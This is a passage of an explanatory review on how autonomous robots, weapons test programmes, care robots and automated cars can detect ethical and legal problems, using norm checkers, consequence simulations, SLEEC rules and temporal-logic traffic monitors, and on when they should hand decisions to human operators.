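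The simulated robot also always knows whether the temperature is above the safety threshold and how many minutes remain before collapse. In a real fire, it would have only rough estimates of both. An error of ten minutes in the time to collapse changes the rescue score by 0.5, and misjudging whether the temperature is above the safety threshold changes it by 1.91. In the example with 40 minutes left, a robot that wrongly took the temperature to be below the safety threshold would calculate a score of 2.56 instead of 4.47, and it would keep the decision at either score threshold.

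The equations give a single number with no margin of error, so the operator would have no sign that anything was wrong. The robot could instead calculate the score for every plausible combination of values and hand over to the operator if any result exceeded the threshold. This would cause many more alerts in thick smoke, but they would come when the robot had the least information about the situation.

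The data set is also somewhat less informative than its size suggests. If all 54 participants rated two versions of four decisions, they gave 432 direct ratings, and much of the rest probably consists of variations they thought up themselves. One person's answers are not independent, because a generally cautious person will tend to be cautious in all of them. Verhagen and colleagues report that the models are statistically significant, which shows that the features are related to the ratings but not that the predictions are accurate enough for a real decision.

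Small differences between the weights are not very reliable for the same reason. In the third equation, one person in the building adds 3.76 to the score, but several people add only 3.26. This difference has no obvious moral reason and may be noise. The researchers describe the models as specific to firefighting and as a simplification of real fires. They mainly wanted to study how people work with such a robot, so the equations only had to be reasonable and easy to interpret. They suggest that others could use the method, rather than the equations, in new fields.

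In later work from the same group, Verhagen's doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) presents TEAMS, a practical firefighting robot system. TEAMS proposes places to drive to, explains its proposals and then drives there by itself, which could help where smoke makes it difficult to steer by camera. The thesis summary does not mention moral scoring in TEAMS.

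### Measuring ethical difficulty in weapons tests

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is trying to measure something similar for autonomous weapons. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for tests that quantify how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. ASIMOV develops these tests, not weapons or their control software. DARPA chose weapons because it considers them the hardest case for such measurements.

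The call described two phases over 24 months and set three criteria for the tests. Coverage is the share of scenarios and systems that a test can assess. Repeatability concerns how much the result changes when the scenario changes slightly. Compactness means using as few dimensions as possible while keeping 90% of the coverage. Repeatability would also matter for a rescue robot, since a score that kept crossing the threshold because of tiny changes would produce repeated contradictory messages.

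When DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors in December 2024, programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". One of them, the software company Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million to lead a team of companies and university researchers. The team published a method and first results in May 2026.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Defense Department's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 135 things a simulation can record, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. For each item, a table converts the conditions of a test into a difficulty between 0 and 100. In the paper's example for detecting vehicles, the conditions are rain, fog, altitude and hours until the sun is highest. Light rain at level 1 corresponds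 to a difficulty of 20, and fog at level 2 to 30. The difficulty of the whole test is the lowest of the four values, so in this case it is at most 20.

Taking the lowest value is cautious when certifying a machine, because a drone that finds a vehicle in thick fog and light rain has not shown that it could do so in heavy rain. The same rule would be reckless in a robot that uses the score to decide when to call a person. Fog at level 9 has a difficulty of 100, but adding light rain would lower the score to 20, and the robot would continue without calling anyone. Such a robot would have to use the score of the most difficult condition.

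All four conditions in this example affect how well the drone can see. DARPA's call had emphasised how weapons reason about complex ethical scenarios rather than how well their software detects objects. The experiment by Diller and colleagues came closer to that aim because it also varied the density and proximity of civilians. They generated 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty for a simulated drone that searches for and reports military targets such as a mobile radar.

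The drone was good at classifying civilians, enemy forces and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even at low levels of difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. To hold back when it should, the drone has to connect what it sees with how its next action would affect people nearby, and better cameras would not give it that ability.

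In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, who work with Lockheed Martin, another ASIMOV contractor, keep law and ethics separate in the score. A 0 means the proposed use of a weapon is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. A letter can follow for ethical abilities beyond the law, such as an A for deliberately reducing harm to civilians even if the mission suffers somewhat. This format prevents ethical merit from hiding a breach of the law, which could happen if the two were added together.

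In one scenario from Arkin and colleagues, a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. They rate the scenario's ethical difficulty before the simulation starts and don't change the rating during the run. Such a rating would help a commander decide whether to send a machine at all. A rescue robot needs a score that it can update as the building around it weakens, which the equations from Rotterdam allow. Arkin and colleagues report no test results for their method.

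Both teams have to combine many measurements into a few, and so would a robot that weighed privacy or property along with danger to life. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) examine how a computer could choose the weights itself. They assume that each ethical attribute can already be measured. Their methods derive the weights from how much an attribute varies across simulated situations, on the grounds that an attribute that stays the same does not help distinguish between options. By this reasoning, casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. A rescue robot that worked this way could give little weight to danger to life in a building where everyone is in equal danger.

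Akay and colleagues compare two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting one's own forces and 4 for proportionality, which here means how acceptable the use of force is. The second scores 8 and 10. A method that uses only the data gives the attributes weights of 0.54 and 0.46, and the first scenario leads by 9.94 to 8.92. A method that combines the same measurements with an expert's prior estimates gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario leads by 9.86 to 4.77.

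## Can rules and simulated consequences reveal an ethical problem?

A score for moral sensitivity is useful only once the robot has detected that there is a decision to make. Researchers have tried two main ways of detecting this. A robot can compare the facts and its planned actions with written norms, or it can simulate its options and look for harm in the results. Most of this work was meant for robots that choose the right action themselves. For a robot that reports to people, the most useful part is the point at which no acceptable action remains.

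### Checking a planned action against norms

The ethical governor, an early design for armed robots, comes from Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012). It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
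2. It tests these statements against every active prohibition from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
3. If nothing forbids the attack, it checks whether the rules of engagement require it. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
4. If they do, it searches weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination that achieves the military aim with the least harm to civilians. If even that would be disproportionate, it blocks the attack.

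In one simulation, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. Its control software orders an attack by default. A stored constraint prohibits attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counts as one. The governor suppresses the attack, and the commander learns which constraint was responsible. This goes further than the safeguard Beyerer and Kirchner recommend, which may block an action without telling anyone why.

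Arkin and colleagues, however, treat doing nothing as permissible, so an armed robot with their governor can always comply with a prohibition by not firing. A rescue robot that stops beside two casualties may let both die. Its norms therefore have to include duties to act, which can conflict with prohibitions or with each other. Because the governor always puts prohibitions first, its operator would learn that the robot had refused to do something, but not that it had left a duty unmet.

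*Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School that built ethical checks into a mission plan. The plan divides an underwater mission into tasks such as searching an area or taking a sample. For each task, the vehicle must answer yes or no when asked whether it can proceed within its ethical constraints. In one test, a person answered for the vehicle. After a "no" for area A, the program dropped that search and moved on to area B, and a second "no" ended the mission. A real vehicle could also pass the decision to command, for example if it was following an enemy submarine that entered a protected marine reserve.

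In this version, an ethical "no" counted as an ordinary task failure, so a commander could have mistaken an ethical problem for a technical one. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, give each task three possible exits: success, failure and constraint. The constraint exit has its own next step, which can be to consult a human commander. People can also test such a plan thoroughly before launch. For example, a plan with five tasks, three exits per task and no loops has at most 3⁵ = 243 routes.

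Brutzman and colleagues assume that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to breach a constraint, but the plan does not specify how. They also assume that the people who wrote the plan have already settled any competing priorities. This does not hold in the rescue example, where the competing priorities appear only when the robot finds the casualties.

Norms can also take the form of examples. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, who worked with Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University, proposed in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) that a robot compare its plan with situations it already knows. In their example, the robot has to bring someone a knife in a kitchen. Its software rates the plan's similarity to an attack from behind with a baseball bat at 0.4465, to a surprise with a bouquet of flowers at 0.4285, and to a person warning others while carrying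 a hot saucepan past them at 0.2910. Because the closest match, the attack, is unacceptable, the robot changes its plan. Once it adds a warning, the saucepan situation becomes the closest match and the robot goes ahead. If no change helps, the procedure returns an error, which a detection component could turn into a report.

The robot decided to add a warning because the baseball bat scored 0.018 higher than the flowers. If the flowers had scored higher, the robot would have approached with the knife without warning. This is one worked example in a position paper, so it doesn't show how often such a search finds the right precedent.

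### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless a certain condition holds", often with a time limit. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) explains how ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users can write such rules together, and how software can check them for mistakes.

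One example is a care robot in a private home. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot has to call the emergency services within two minutes. If it finds a person on the floor, it has to call within four minutes, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the person refuses help and the alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule now requires a call by minute 3, while the other rule forbids one until minute 4. Software that checks the rules finds this conflict before anyone builds the robot, and the designers can remove it by shortening the ban to one minute.

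Another check finds a more dangerous flaw. The robot would never call for help for an unconscious person, who cannot agree to the call but may need help most. Calinescu and colleagues correct the rule so that it bans calling without agreement only when the person responds. The robot then needs a new ability to check for a response, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. The software can find such flaws because people have listed what the robot must remain able to do and what must never happen, but it cannot find a gap that concerns something on neither list.

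All of this happens before the robot goes into service. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies SLEEC rules while the robot is running. One program translates sensor data into conditions, such as "the patient is not exercising". A formal model of the rules then determines what the robot must do, and another program turns those requirements into tasks that override the robot's other plans. The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals.

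In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the system always selected the action that the rules required. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The test program supplied the conditions directly, so the robot didn't have to perceive anything, and the answers used to check the system came from the same rules. The tests show that the software applies its rules correctly and quickly, but not that the rules are good. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated a single rule on a real humanoid robot, and their prototype did not yet handle time limits.

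Even the word "unless" can cause trouble. One of the nine rules tells the robot to show the next exercise when the patient has stopped exercising. It has three exceptions:

- if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them;
- if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do;
- if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

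The program works down this list and stops at the first exception that does not apply. If a patient completes every repetition but gets hurt, the program stops at once, and the robot shows the next exercise without alerting anyone. In the rule language of Calinescu and colleagues, the last applicable exception takes priority, so the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary programming to deal with severe injuries. A rescue robot would be safer if every alert to a person were in a separate rule, where no earlier condition could switch it off.

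### Simulating what happens next

A consequence engine is a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the robot's normal control software. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) explain it with the example of a robot and a person both heading towards a hole. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the result for both the robot and the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

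| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Move ahead to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Move ahead to the right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves right and bumps into the person, which is normally forbidden but keeps them out of the hole.

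Winfield and colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, played the part of a person. The robot with the engine headed it off every time. They then added another "person" at the same distance from the hole, so that both were in danger at about the same time. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, in 33 runs, the robot saved both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times.

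The robot had enough time to save one of the two "people". In the 14 failures, it set off towards one, switched to the other and arrived too late for either. The researchers had deliberately given it no rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should write one. A robot designed to report problems could have called for help before it began to switch, because its simulation had already predicted danger for both.

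Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, built another version for humanoid robots. It stopped a second robot from walking into danger, even when this meant disobeying an order. To prevent needless switching, the software imposes an action only if its score is at least 0.2 better than the next best. In a dilemma where rescuing either of two people scores equally well, however, neither action would lead by 0.2, so the software would not intervene and the robot would continue with whatever it was doing. This situation did not arise in the experiments, because only one robot played the role of a person.

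*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes later research that used the engine to make robots safer and to let them imitate each other's goals. It also describes a proposal for robots to speak their simulated actions aloud as stories for other robots. A rescue robot would need a similar ability to explain to people what it expects to happen.

### When no option is acceptable

*Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) describes software that detects some norm violations and calls an ethical reasoning program if every possible action would violate a norm. A robot designed to report problems could consult a person at that point.

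This gives a simple formal test. Let A be the set of all options open to the robot, including waiting, and let V(a) be the set of norms that option a would breach. The robot faces a dilemma if

V(a) ≠ ∅ for every a in A

or in words, if no option has an empty list of breaches. A similar test works for simulations. Let h(a) be the worst harm that the simulation predicts for any person under option a, and let s be the level at which harm counts as serious. The robot should report if

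min h(a) ≥ s, taken over all a in A

which means that even the best option includes serious harm to someone.

Both tests are only as reliable as the list of options. If the robot overlooks a way of saving everyone, such as calling a second robot, it will report a dilemma that doesn't exist. If the list includes an option the robot cannot carry out, it may miss a real dilemma.

Louise Dennis and colleagues worked on the related problem of proving that a robot will choose the least bad option. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) sets out the definitions behind one such system. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how serious it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. The robot prefers plans that violate the fewest and least serious principles. Such a policy may not settle the choice between two casualties, because each plan violates the same principle once.

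In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events, to a new version of the consequence engine. Their simulated world was a five-by-five grid with a robot, two people and a hole in the centre. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. One property they wrote for the program to check was that if the robot's chosen action leads to a person falling in, every alternative does too.

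This property would make dilemmas easy to detect. The robot would only have to check the action it has chosen, because if that action is predicted to lead to a fall, no other action avoids one. But without a step that reports the dilemma, the robot would carry out the least bad action and nobody would learn that it had faced a hard choice.

Such proofs apply only to the model. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They did prove that the robot saved anyone it knew to be in danger and could reach safely. This held for both people only because of how the simulation was set up. Whenever both moved towards the hole at once, the second was out of reach, so the robot never had to choose between two people it could have saved.

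Adding up the harm to all people, as the engine does, is also a moral assumption. With Winfield's numbers, three low-speed collisions (12) count as worse than one fall into the hole (10). A proof that the robot follows this scoring perfectly would not expose the assumption, and the robot could still let one person die to prevent three low-speed collisions.

More recent research extends formal checking to other settings. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites work by Ghosh and Smith on changing surroundings and groups of machines, with a drone as the case study. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks risk-based ethical decisions using Petri nets, a mathematical way of modelling processes. Both mainly address whether a machine decides correctly rather than when it should call a person.

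### Two casualties and one stretcher

The rescue example shows how the two tests would work. Suppose a robot finds two unconscious people, A and B, in a room and can carry only one at a time. It needs four minutes to take someone to safety and three minutes to return. Smoke will make the room deadly after six minutes. Under an invented rule, when the robot finds a casualty who cannot walk, it must start carrying them within five minutes unless someone else has taken over. The simulation scores survival without serious injury as 0 and death as 10, and the threshold s for serious harm is 8.

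| Option | Rule for A | Rule for B | Harm to A | Harm to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry A first | Met | Breached | 0 | 10 |
| Carry B first | Breached | Met | 10 | 0 |
| Stay and wait | Breached | Breached | 10 | 10 |

The rule test triggers a report because every row contains a breach. The simulation test triggers one because the worst harm in every row is 10, which is above the threshold. With either test, the robot can report when it finds the casualties, before picking anyone up. The tests provide a comparison between permissible options, which is missing from the seven stages of Beyerer and co-authors.

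Small design differences could prevent the robot from reporting the problem. If the rule only required it to start carrying "a casualty", one trip would satisfy the rule and the robot would leave the second person out of its calculation. The robot also has to apply the rule to its whole plan. If it checked only its current situation, it would not detect the breach until five minutes had passed, when it was already on its way back from the first trip.

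The robot should report a problem even if the simulated harms are not exactly equal. If smoke reached B a little more slowly and the predicted harm to B fell to 9, carrying A first would be slightly less harmful than carrying B first. B would still be left in deadly smoke, and the test would still trigger a report because 9 is above the threshold. Without a report, something irrelevant could determine who is rescued first. In the set-up used by Dennis and colleagues, the robot chooses among equally ethical actions by how close they bring it to its destination. A rescue robot with this program might first carry whichever casualty was on the more convenient route.

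The two methods can also give different results when conditions change. If the smoke took ten minutes to become deadly, the robot could return after seven minutes and save both people. The simulation would predict no serious harm, but the five-minute rule would still trigger a report. That report would be a false alarm unless there were a good reason for the shorter limit, such as untreated injuries that the simulation left out.

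### Missing rules and wrong facts

De Sanctis and colleagues count a situation as ethically acceptable when none of their rules applies, provided the rules are complete. In interviews, four academic experts on SLEEC rules reviewed the list for the rehabilitation robot, and one contributed a rule that the researchers had missed. The interviews did not include patients or nurses, who might have noticed other gaps. Calinescu and colleagues say it is difficult to determine when a set of rules is sufficient, and they quote Alan Turing on the impossibility of writing rules for every circumstance.

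Simulation can fill some of these gaps. There may be no rule against opening a particular door, but a simulation could show that smoke would then spread into a stairwell full of people. The simulation must model both the smoke and the people, and it must count the relevant kind of harm. An engine that scores only collisions and falls would not flag filming an undressed casualty, but a simple rule about images would. A rescue robot would therefore do better to use both methods and report a problem if either finds one. It would miss fewer problems, but people would have to deal with the false alarms from both.

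Neither method helps if the robot has the facts wrong, and the main experiments did little to test this. Winfield's robots received their positions from a tracking system, and the researchers told the robot where the hole was. Vanderelst and Winfield used overhead cameras, and De Sanctis and colleagues supplied the conditions by computer. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately, but acknowledged that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. In a burning building, a robot might fail to recognise a casualty under a blanket, and then neither a rule nor a simulation would produce an alert.

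One partial remedy is to include uncertainty in the rules. Sarathy and colleagues give each rule an interval between 0 and 1. The lower number shows how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and the gap up to the higher number shows how much remains unknown. In their kitchen example, the rule that a sharp-edged object can be used for cutting has an interval of 0.8 to 1. The camera is 0.95 certain of the sharp edge, and the robot is fully certain that it is in a kitchen. The lower number for the conclusion is therefore

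0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.76

If a rule with the same interval concluded that a person was in danger, but smoke reduced the camera's certainty to 0.5, the result would be an interval from 0.40 to 1. The evidence for danger would be fairly weak, but there would be no evidence against it. A yes-or-no check like the one in the naval mission plans would have to classify this as either danger or no danger. A robot that kept the interval could tell incident command that it might have found someone in danger.

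A robot can also compare its predictions with what happens. Arkin and colleagues designed software that estimates civilian harm before an attack and compares it with the harm observed afterwards. If the harm is much greater than expected, the robot loses access to its most destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. A rescue robot could compare the predicted and measured spread of smoke, and hand over more decisions to people if its forecasts were inaccurate. This would help only after the robot had made its first mistake.

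People are harder to predict than smoke. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment with humanoid robots, one robot predicted the movements of another, which stood in for a person, by assuming it would walk in a straight line towards whichever of two places it was facing. The assumption held because the researchers had programmed the second robot to walk that way. A frightened resident may turn round to look for a child, and a simulation that left this out could wrongly predict a safe escape.

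### How much computing it takes

Evaluating rules takes little computing time. De Sanctis and colleagues tested artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one clause. Doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time, which was about 0.3 seconds for around 300 clauses. A set similar in size to an existing set of 39 rules for a car took 15 milliseconds on average. These figures do not include the time a robot needs to interpret camera images, which may be much longer.

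Simulation is more demanding. Winfield's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine updated its results every half second. It could therefore simulate 300 seconds of events per update, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. In the stretcher example, looking 10 seconds ahead would reveal no harm, because the smoke becomes deadly only after six minutes. To include the return trip, the robot has to simulate at least seven minutes, or 420 seconds, for each option, so even one option would take more than the 300 seconds available per update.

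A decision of this kind doesn't need two updates a second. If the robot took five seconds per update, the same simulator could cover 3,000 seconds, enough for seven options. Computers have become faster since 2014, but smoke in a damaged building is much harder to simulate than three small robots on a flat floor.

The number of options also grows quickly. Five casualties can be carried out in 120 different orders. To detect a dilemma, the robot only has to establish that no order saves everyone, which doesn't require finding the best one. If all five are in the same room and each round trip takes seven minutes, the last person has to wait 28 minutes whatever the order, and the robot can compare this with the time left before the smoke becomes deadly. If they are in different rooms with different amounts of time left, it may have to search through many orders. It could send a provisional report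 when the first few fail, and withdraw it if a later order works.

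## How can a robot notice that the law is at issue?

Beyerer and co-authors name five kinds of legal problem, but only two of them, personality rights and property, regularly leave signs that sensors can pick up. A camera can show a face and a map can show whose land the robot is crossing, but a robot in a burning stairwell cannot detect from its surroundings whether the fire brigade's insurance covers it.

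| Legal problem | Signs a robot could detect | What it would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Personality rights | A face, a body, a voice, a name on a letter | Whether the person agreed, and who will see the images |
| Property | A fence, a locked door, a boundary on a map | Who owns the thing, and whether the emergency justifies damaging it |
| Responsibility | An order from an unknown sender, contradictory orders, a lost link | Who had authority at that moment |
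| Insurance | Leaving an area to which the policy is limited | Whether the policy covers this mission |
| Liability | A collision, a broken object | Who caused the damage and who has to pay |

The last three depend mostly on documents and on what people agreed beforehand. If a policy covers the robot only within a certain area, someone can enter that area as a limit, and the robot can check its position against it. Questions of fault usually come up after the mission, when investigators reconstruct what happened. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys methods for making automated cars obey the law, and one of the systems it describes keeps a record for this purpose. An entry might state that the car crossed a lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle. A rescue robot that broke a door could likewise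 record who gave the order, what it had heard from inside and how much force it used, without having to work out who is liable.

### Faces, homes and locked doors

Section 201a of Germany's Criminal Code is an example of a privacy rule that a robot could check only in part. Among other things, it makes it an offence to take a picture of someone inside a home without authority, or a picture that puts a person's helplessness on display, if this violates their most private sphere. A robot that finds an unconscious resident can detect several of these elements, because its map shows a flat and its camera shows a person lying still on the floor. But it cannot tell from the image whether the picture was taken without authority. A fire brigade normally has good reason to film while it searches, but that reason weakens when someone later wants the same pictures for a training course or a press release.

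It would therefore make sense to check for privacy problems when images reach new people or serve a new purpose, as well as when the camera first shows a person. In their white paper, Beyerer and co-authors recommend logging all data from a mission and letting people decide afterwards what the robot should learn from. This adds to the difficulty, because by then the log already contains images of the resident on the floor. A detector could mark such images during recording, so that whoever selects the training data sees the mark before the pictures.

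A face detector alone would be a poor way to notice that an image raises a legal issue. In smoke, the robot may rely on a thermal camera, which shows a body without recognisable features, yet neighbours could still identify the person from the address. A rule that responds to any human shape inside a home would catch this case, but it would also trigger an alert or an automatic restriction for almost every casualty found indoors. Restricting the images automatically is probably better than asking the operator each time.

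Property raises a different problem, because the robot must know exactly where it is. Satellite positioning works badly indoors, and an error of two metres can place the robot on the wrong side of a wall between two flats. A locked door is easier to notice than a legal boundary, but whether the robot may force it open depends on the law. Under section 904 of Germany's Civil Code, an owner may not forbid someone to damage a thing if this is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately great compared with the damage. The owner can then claim compensation. Fire brigades usually act under their own state's fire service law, which gives them wider powers, but someone still has to judge what is necessary. The robot's report should therefore include the likely damage as well as the evidence that someone is inside.

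### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

Researchers have made the most progress on detecting legal problems in road traffic. They translate a traffic rule into temporal logic, a notation for statements about when something must hold. A program called a monitor then checks the vehicle's recorded or planned motion against the formula. Like SLEEC rules, these formulas can include time limits and exceptions, but they can also handle quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance.

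Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, explain that compliance with traffic law is difficult to monitor because the law uses vague concepts such as a safe distance, while a vehicle's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations. Using a program that checks mathematical proofs, they wrote the rule in abstract form and then replaced each vague term with a calculation. Such a proof shows that the monitor computes the chosen definition correctly, but not that a court would choose the same definition.

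In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did this for a set of German motorway rules. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check. Only then did they define the terms mathematically and combine them into formulas. Their rule on distance reads, slightly simplified:

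G(same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬O₍₀,₃₎(other car cuts in) ⇒ gap > d)

G means "at all times", and O₍₀,₃₎ means "at some point in the last three seconds". The rule therefore requires a gap larger than d from every car ahead in the same lane, but gives the driver three seconds to restore the gap if another car has just cut in. The distance d is large enough to avoid a crash even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

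d = v² / (2 × 10.0) − w² / (2 × 10.5) + 0.3v

Here v is the speed of the following car and w that of the car in front, both in metres per second. The formula assumes that they can brake at 10.0 and 10.5 metres per second squared, and that the following car reacts after 0.3 seconds. If both drive at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, the result is

d = 45.0 − 42.9 + 9.0 = 11.1 metres

Now suppose that another car cuts in only 8 metres ahead, also at 30 metres per second.

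| Moment | Gap | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 8.0 m | 11.1 m | Too close, but the three seconds have just begun |
| After three seconds, speed unchanged | 8.0 m | 11.1 m | Breach |
| After three seconds, following car has slowed steadily to 29 m/s | 9.5 m | 7.9 m | No breach |

The monitor also calculates a margin, the actual gap minus the required gap. It is −3.1 metres in the second row and +1.6 metres in the third. A robot could use a shrinking margin as an early warning before it breaks any rule.

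The formula gives a precise distance, but it isn't clear that this is the distance the law requires. The German statute requires only a sufficient distance. Manas and colleagues write that Maierhofer's group drew on court interpretations and on the German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres. At 108 km/h that would be 54 metres, almost five times the result of the formula. At this speed, police can fine drivers who stay closer than a quarter of the reading, or 27 metres. An automated car 15 metres behind another would pass the check, although a human driver could be fined for the same gap. Much of the difference comes from the formula's reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, the formula gives 32 metres.

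Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. Only 62.92% of the vehicles kept even the distance that the formula requires, 77.92% kept to the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed all the rules tested. A monitor that reported every breach would have raised an alert about nearly two-thirds of these drivers within seconds. Without the distance rule, it would still have raised an alert about more than a quarter of them.

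These figures also cast doubt on a popular way of making vague terms precise. Yu and colleagues' monitor, as described by Manas and colleagues, uses thresholds derived from large sets of human driving data, such as how far a car may drift sideways before it counts as interfering with a neighbouring car. Another group allows cars to exceed the speed limit by 5%, to match how police enforce it. Such thresholds keep alerts rare, and courts do consider what a reasonable driver would do. But if many drivers follow too closely, a threshold based on their driving will allow it.

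Measurement errors can also make the monitor miss a breach. If the sensors overestimate the speed of the car in front by 1 metre per second, the calculated required gap in the example falls from 11.1 to 8.2 metres. The monitor would then fail to flag a real gap of 10 metres, which is too short.

Some of these rules would apply to a rescue robot with little change. CommonRoad's *Repair to Drive* summarises one part of the speed rule as requiring a car to drive slowly enough to avoid colliding with vehicles it cannot yet see. In smoke, the same rule would protect people on the floor. A robot that can see one metre ahead, reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared could drive at up to about 1.1 metres per second.

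### How early a monitor can raise the alarm

A monitor that checks the planned route as well as past motion can detect a breach before it happens. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, place such a monitor between the software that plans the route and the software that steers. For each rule, it calculates the time-to-violation, when the current plan would first break the rule, and the time-to-comply, the last moment at which the car can still change its plan to comply.

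One of their examples is the rule that a car must stand still in front of a stop line for a minimum time before entering the junction. Suppose a car is 40 metres from the line, travels at 10 metres per second and plans to drive straight through. It would break the rule in 4 seconds. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it must start braking after 27.5 metres at the latest. The time-to-comply is therefore 2.75 seconds.

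The software uses this time to repair the plan, keeping the lawful first part and searching for a lawful continuation. If none exists, the car can switch to a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible, or to a fail-safe manoeuvre. Lin and colleagues tested the repair method in simulators and on a research vehicle, which obeyed the stop-line rule. They found the repairs reliable and fast enough for real-time driving.

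A robot that reports to people should call someone when the repair fails. A failed repair is the legal counterpart of the test for dilemmas, in which every option breaches a norm. The software can also identify which rules conflict, which is more useful to the operator than a bare warning. The time-to-comply indicates how long the operator has to answer. In a car that is often too short, but a rescue robot moving at half a metre per second would take 20 seconds to reach a closed zone 10 metres ahead. However, the method predicts the most likely behaviour of others, so the operator may have less time if someone does something unexpected.

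Monitors can also check duties to act, which the ethical governor's prohibitions did not cover. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives a rule for traffic lights in the form

G((φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃) ⇒ F₍₀,₁₀₀₎ φ₄)

where the first three conditions together mean that the light has turned green and nothing blocks the way, φ₄ means that the car starts moving, and F₍₀,₁₀₀₎ means "at some point within the next 100 time units". A privacy rule for the rescue robot could have the same form. Whenever the camera shows a person inside a home, the images must switch to a restricted screen within one second. A monitor would notice if this failed to happen, even though the robot had done nothing that a rule forbids.

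Exceptions are harder to handle. A car must not cross a solid line, but it may have to in order to pass a stalled vehicle. Manas and colleagues describe two solutions. One adds layers of exceptions to a basic rule, so that the monitor can distinguish a justified breach from an unjustified one. The other is a rulebook that ranks all the rules. In one version, ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians come first, then traffic law, then customs such as merging in turn. When two rules conflict, the car breaks the lower-ranked one. A rulebook settles the conflict without asking anyone, so engineers who want a person to decide would have to make the car send a report whenever it is about to break an important rule.

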